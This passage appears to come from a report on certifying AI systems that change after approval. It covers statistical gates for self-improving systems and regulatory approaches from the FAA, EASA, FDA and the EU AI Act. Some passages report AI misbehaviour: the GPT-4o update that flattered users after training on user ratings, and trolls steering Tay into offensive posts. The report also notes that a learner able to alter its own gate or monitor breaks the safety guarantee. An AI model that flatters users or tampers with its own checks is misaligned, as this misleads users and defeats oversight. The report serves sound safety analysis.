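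The obstacle also depends on requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper sketches proofs that certain expected-utility maximizers would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks.

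Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with these results. In one theorem, the agent makes all its future choices in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self that it can't predict. Another theorem assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable. An agent that does not want to change could also preserve its faults, so stability would be useful only if the agent was safe to begin with.

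### An error budget for updates

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. A gate compares each proposed update with the current system on fresh examples and accepts the update only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

Any such test can make mistakes, and the mistakes add up. If developers try 40 useless updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget, δ, for the system's whole life. One way to divide it is to let update i pass by mistake with a probability of at most

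δ / (i(i + 1))

Since 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), most terms in the sum cancel, and the chances of a mistake allowed for the first n updates add up to δ × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always less than δ. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed this total, even if each update depends on the earlier ones.

The test becomes stricter each time, so it needs more evidence. If an update improves the average score by μ, where scores run from 0 to 1, the gate will accept it with a probability of at least 1 − β if the number of examples exceeds

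(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where α is the error allowed for that update. The table uses a total budget of 5%, an improvement of two percentage points and a 90% chance of acceptance.

| Update | Error allowed | Budget used so far | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.3% | 69,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.5% | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 126,000 |

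The hundredth update needs only about twice as much evidence as the first. But Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence available to each test is limited, the gate will accept only finitely many updates. This supports a modest version of Lee's thesis, that a system with a fixed lifetime error budget and limited evidence for each change eventually stops changing.

The guarantee also requires that updates can't alter the gate, its test data or its record of the budget. Rejected updates must count against the budget too, because otherwise developers could resubmit a bad update until it passed by luck.

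Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed updates on a small numerical task. When the system accepted every proposal that looked better on eight examples, 76.5% of the sequences included an update that brought no improvement. With the error budget, no sequence did, and the final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but the tests required about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every update at the same 5% level also produced no such mistakes and required fewer comparisons than the error budget.

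In another set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of sequences with a mistake from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that had no effect. The stricter gate also rejected more real improvements, so the systems ended up performing worse.

The gate has been tried only briefly on a real learning system, an image classifier. It accepted one update that raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, then rejected another that had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test. Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results, on small images and a simulated lunar lander, as certified improvements.

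A more permissive gate limits the proportion of accepted updates that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies one to AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools. Each accepted update makes the next test less strict than it would otherwise be, so the system can keep changing for longer. A language model helps divide the budget among proposals but can't increase the total, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model divides it.

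They tested this gate on question answering, reading and programming. When agents accepted every update that scored higher, an average of 46% of the accepted updates brought no real improvement. With the new gate, that share was under 3%, and the agents' final scores were higher than with stricter statistical gates. The guarantee assumes that reusing test questions inflates the scores by no more than a chosen amount.

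A limit on the proportion of bad updates still allows some. With a 5% limit, about ten of the 200 updates an agent accepts could be bad. Developers can also choose to tolerate small losses, which may accumulate. If they tolerate losses of up to one percentage point, 20 updates that each lose 0.9 points would add up to a loss of 18 points, though none would count as unacceptable. Statisticians have studied this kind of decline in medical software and call it bio-creep.

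Both gates measure average performance, so an update that makes a car slightly better on ordinary trips but causes one extra fatal crash per million trips could pass either.

### Systems that users changed

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a claim on Tay's website that the bot became smarter the more people chatted with it. Trolls soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, so Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company's head of research apologized two days after the launch. Some of Tay's data came from people who were trying to make it misbehave, so even a sound statistical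 method would have produced wrong results if it treated their messages as a fair sample.

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is harder to dismiss because the company tested it before release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and validate their doubts. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

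The new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

An error budget would not have helped if the gate had measured what users liked, because users did seem to like the new version. Collecting more ratings would only have strengthened the case for releasing it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short trial can't measure those changes, however many people take part.

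OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Some products change much faster. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, said they retrained the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, using data on whether users accepted the suggestions. With ten updates a day, the last update of the year would have an error allowance of about 4 in a billion. By the formula above, 175,000 examples would be enough to detect a two-point improvement, and a popular product could collect that many quickly. Deciding what to measure is harder, because a programmer may accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw.

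The table compares what engineers can promise when different parts of a system change.

| What changes | What engineers can promise | Main assumption | What breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller, under a fixed monitor | The invariant holds after every update | The system model and the monitor's inputs are accurate | Worse perception, or a learner that can alter the monitor |
| The estimate of disturbances | The vehicle probably stays safe | Disturbances depend on the vehicle's state and fit the statistical model | A sudden change that leaves no time to retreat |
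| The list of candidate models | Every state is safe | One candidate stays accurate, and all the remaining ones permit some action | A situation that no remaining model describes |
| The weights, within a certified region | The certified property still holds | The property covers the hazards the system meets | A new task with different hazards |
| The whole system, with an adapted proof | The new model meets its specification | The revised equations describe the real system | An error in the equations |
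| The whole system, rewritten only on proof | Each rewrite raises expected utility | The axioms are true | A false axiom about the environment |
| The whole system, with a lifetime error budget | The chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement is at most δ | Fresh test examples resemble real use | Distribution shift or a poor measure of improvement |
| The whole system, with a limit on the share of bad updates | On average, the share stays below the limit | Reusing test data inflates scores only slightly | A poor measure, or many small losses |
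| Behaviour learned directly from users, with no gate or monitor | Nothing | None | Not applicable |

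## What regulators accept from systems that change after approval

A company can retrain a programming tool several times a day without permission, but a public authority must first approve an autopilot or software that guides a heart scan. The approval covers a particular product, so regulators need a rule for what happens when that product changes.

Aviation authorities have so far worked on approving AI that stays fixed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU's AI Act also allow some later changes if the developer described them in advance. Some researchers would go further and let the approval itself change as evidence comes in.

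### Aviation approves one version at a time

The FAA's July 2024 roadmap sets out a policy of assuring every retrained network again. This policy follows from how aircraft engineers normally check a change. They start with the requirements for the whole aircraft and derive increasingly detailed ones for the software, so they can trace what a changed line of code affects. The FAA observes that machine learning prevents this tracing. Nobody can derive a network's weights from a requirement or trace them back to one, and retraining may change all of them at once.

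The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can update their systems. In-service data may reveal a fault quickly, but developers can't deploy the correction until it has gone through its own assurance. The agency therefore wants assurance methods that require work in proportion to the change.

The FAA has no established route for approving AI that keeps learning in flight. Such a system might learn something inaccurate, or something that holds only in the situations it has encountered, and become less safe than the version that was approved. The FAA thinks these systems might need new regulations that require constant monitoring or recurrent certification, but it gives this work a low priority. In 2024 it thought methods for highly critical systems that have finished learning might be possible in three to five years, and expected systems that keep learning to remain at the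 earliest research stage for more than three years.

*First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Soudain, 2021) set out the first machine learning objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). These also covered only models "frozen" at the time of approval and excluded adaptive and online learning.

EASA does not yet accept even frozen networks for every use. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. In its March 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA said it would not at first accept networks trained on labelled examples at level A or B. It would accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. EASA plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

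In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the guidance for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself allow systems to learn in flight, since developers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) warned that AI may be sensitive to model updates and suggested asking how operators will detect falling performance after deployment. The paper doesn't mention approving a system that learns in service.

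Formal European rules were still only proposals then. EASA had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's September paper lists only the November proposal.

Manufacturers often show that they meet such rules by following an industry standard. For AI, this is to be ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), which a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing. The FAA's 2024 timetable gave no date for it. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still listed the committee among the groups EASA works with, and the agency's September 2026 paper mentions no finished standard. The FAA describes the planned standard as one for learned AI, so it would not settle how to approve a system that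 learns in flight. Meanwhile, applicants in the United States agree on criteria with the FAA project by project. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in September 2024, found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Medical devices can have a plan for changes

In December 2022 the US Congress gave medical regulators another option. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with a device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer may later make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI, which it finalized in December 2024, asks for three things:

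1. A description of the planned modifications. They should be few and specific, and the device must keep its intended use.
2. A protocol for making and validating them. It covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, and it fixes the pass marks in advance.
3. An assessment of their impact. It weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

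Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain a hospital monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. The protocol might require fewer false alarms on fresh data and 95% confidence that the new version catches more than 94% of emergencies. A version that catches 960 of 1,000 emergencies would pass, but one that catches 96 of 100 would fail, because a test that small can only rule out rates below about 91%. The protocol therefore has to specify the size of the test as well as the pass mark.

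The FDA has used a similar example to show the limits of a plan. The plan could cover changes that reduce false alarms. If the manufacturer found that the software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wanted to advertise this, it would need a new submission.

Caption Guidance was one of the first authorized devices with a change control plan, which allows for future modifications. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, before Congress had written the option into law. The software tells the user how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one of the supporting studies, eight nurses with no expertise in ultrasound used it to take standard heart images, and five cardiologists judged the quality. The FDA later singled out the device partly because its maker had used such a plan.

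The guidance also covers updates that software installs automatically and updates that differ between hospitals, so the FDA could in principle authorize a device that learns in use. The protocol would work much like the statistical gates that Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues propose for self-improving systems, except that a regulator would have examined the gate first. A plan has the same weakness as those gates, because a manufacturer can write tests only for the problems it foresees, as OpenAI found with its flattering version of GPT-4o.

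### The EU AI Act on systems that continue to learn

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, mentions learning systems. Its main provisions on these systems apply to "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. A hiring tool might underrate people who have changed careers. Employers then hire few of them, so the tool gets little evidence that they do well, and retraining strengthens the mistake. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and mitigate any loops that remain.

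Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The provider must describe these changes in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

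This resembles the FDA's plan, but the outside scrutiny can be much weaker. The FDA reviews a plan before it authorizes the device. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the system may start to learn before anyone outside the company has examined the planned changes.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

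Cars and aircraft are mostly outside this scheme, because the Act reaches them through their own safety laws. EASA's 2025 proposal responds to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which contains the provision on feedback loops. European aviation rules therefore have to take account of feedback loops, but Section 2 does not require EASA to accept changes fixed in advance, because the exemption for them is in a different section.

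### Revising the approval as evidence comes in

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, object that conventional certification tests a system late, often when it is already in use, and struggles when its assumptions turn out to be false. They propose that certifiers approve particular uses in particular contexts, and keep revising the list. They describe three stages of testing:

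1. In early-phase testing, engineers check the design in a laboratory and build a mathematical model of the system, leaving unknown quantities as parameters.
2. In transitional testing, they try the system in real or realistic surroundings under close control, and deliberately look for conditions in which it fails.
3. In confirmatory testing, the system works in its approved uses and contexts under heavy monitoring, which the certifiers can relax as they learn more.

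A project can move back to an earlier stage at any time, and what engineers learn may change the design as well as the list of approved uses.

One example is a delivery drone that must land at once if it loses its wireless connection, and so could land on a delivery robot. The connection fails more often in a city, where dense concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone may be safe enough in a suburb but not in a city.

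Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery has 20 stages, the drone loses its connection with probability p at each, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that a robot is underneath when it lands. The risk per delivery is then about 20 × p / 50. If the certifiers accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, p must be below 1 in 4,000. By the 3/p rule for testing, about 12,000 stages, or 600 deliveries, without a lost connection would establish this at 95% confidence, and the certifiers could approve deliveries in the suburb. If p in the city turned out to be 1 in 500, the risk there would be about 8 in 10,000. The designers might then make the drone land only on roofs, where no robots would be underneath, and apply again.

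Bakirtzis and colleagues believe this approach also suits systems that learn. They argue that engineers can keep refining the model's parameters, in reply to the objection that such a system offers nothing stable to test. The drone example doesn't fully support this, because the parameter engineers refine describes the wireless network, which stays much the same while they measure it. If the drone's own software kept learning, flights by last month's version would be weaker evidence about this month's.

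Their comparison with medicines has a similar limit. The FDA first allows a drug in restricted trials and approves wider use only as evidence accumulates. But the drug's chemical formula stays the same, so the early trials remain evidence about the product that patients eventually take.

### What each approach holds fixed

| Approach | Treated as settled | Open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system (FAA, EASA) | The design, the weights and the expected operating conditions | Nothing, until a new version goes through assurance |
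| Approve changes in advance (FDA, AI Act) | The intended use, the kinds of change and the way the developer will control them | The system itself, within the plan |
| Reassess continuously (Bakirtzis and colleagues) | The acceptable level of risk | The approved uses and contexts, the model and the design |

The main complaint about freezing is that it delays improvements, including safety improvements. If a correction to a fleet's software would prevent four injuries a month, a six-month review leads to 24 avoidable injuries. The US government raised a similar concern in September 2025, when it asked the public which rules hold back AI. One example in the notice (Federal Register, 2025) was approval methods designed for static products "rather than adaptive or continuously learning systems".

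A frozen system can also become less safe through distribution shift, for example when a hospital buys new scanners. The FAA expects operators to watch for such changes through the monitoring that every approved aircraft already receives.

Defenders of review can answer that the figure of 24 injuries depends on the correction working, which is what the review is meant to establish. Until someone has checked the new version, the evidence for the old one doesn't apply to it. Frequent updates also leave little time to collect new evidence. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly ten hours a day and receive new software every month. Each version flies about 300,000 hours, and a month without failures shows only that it fails less than about once in 100,000 hours. The most critical functions on an airliner must be about 10,000 times more reliable than that. Regulators therefore have to base approval on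 an analysis of the design, and the analysis of one network doesn't cover the retrained version.

The reply is weaker where failures are common enough to measure in tests. A thousand fresh cases were enough to check an update to the hospital monitor, so advance approval is reasonable there if the tests measure the right things. It would be a poor way to approve an autopilot, which must fail so rarely that a test of that size couldn't measure its failure rate.

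An authority could also freeze only part of a system. It could approve the braking controller and its sensors in fixed form but let the driving algorithm change, because the proof doesn't depend on that algorithm. The FAA's research plans include runtime monitors of this kind. The FAA also wants to know why designers would keep the secondary system as a backup if it can guarantee safety by itself. The braking controller is kept as a backup because, without the driving algorithm, it can only stop the car.
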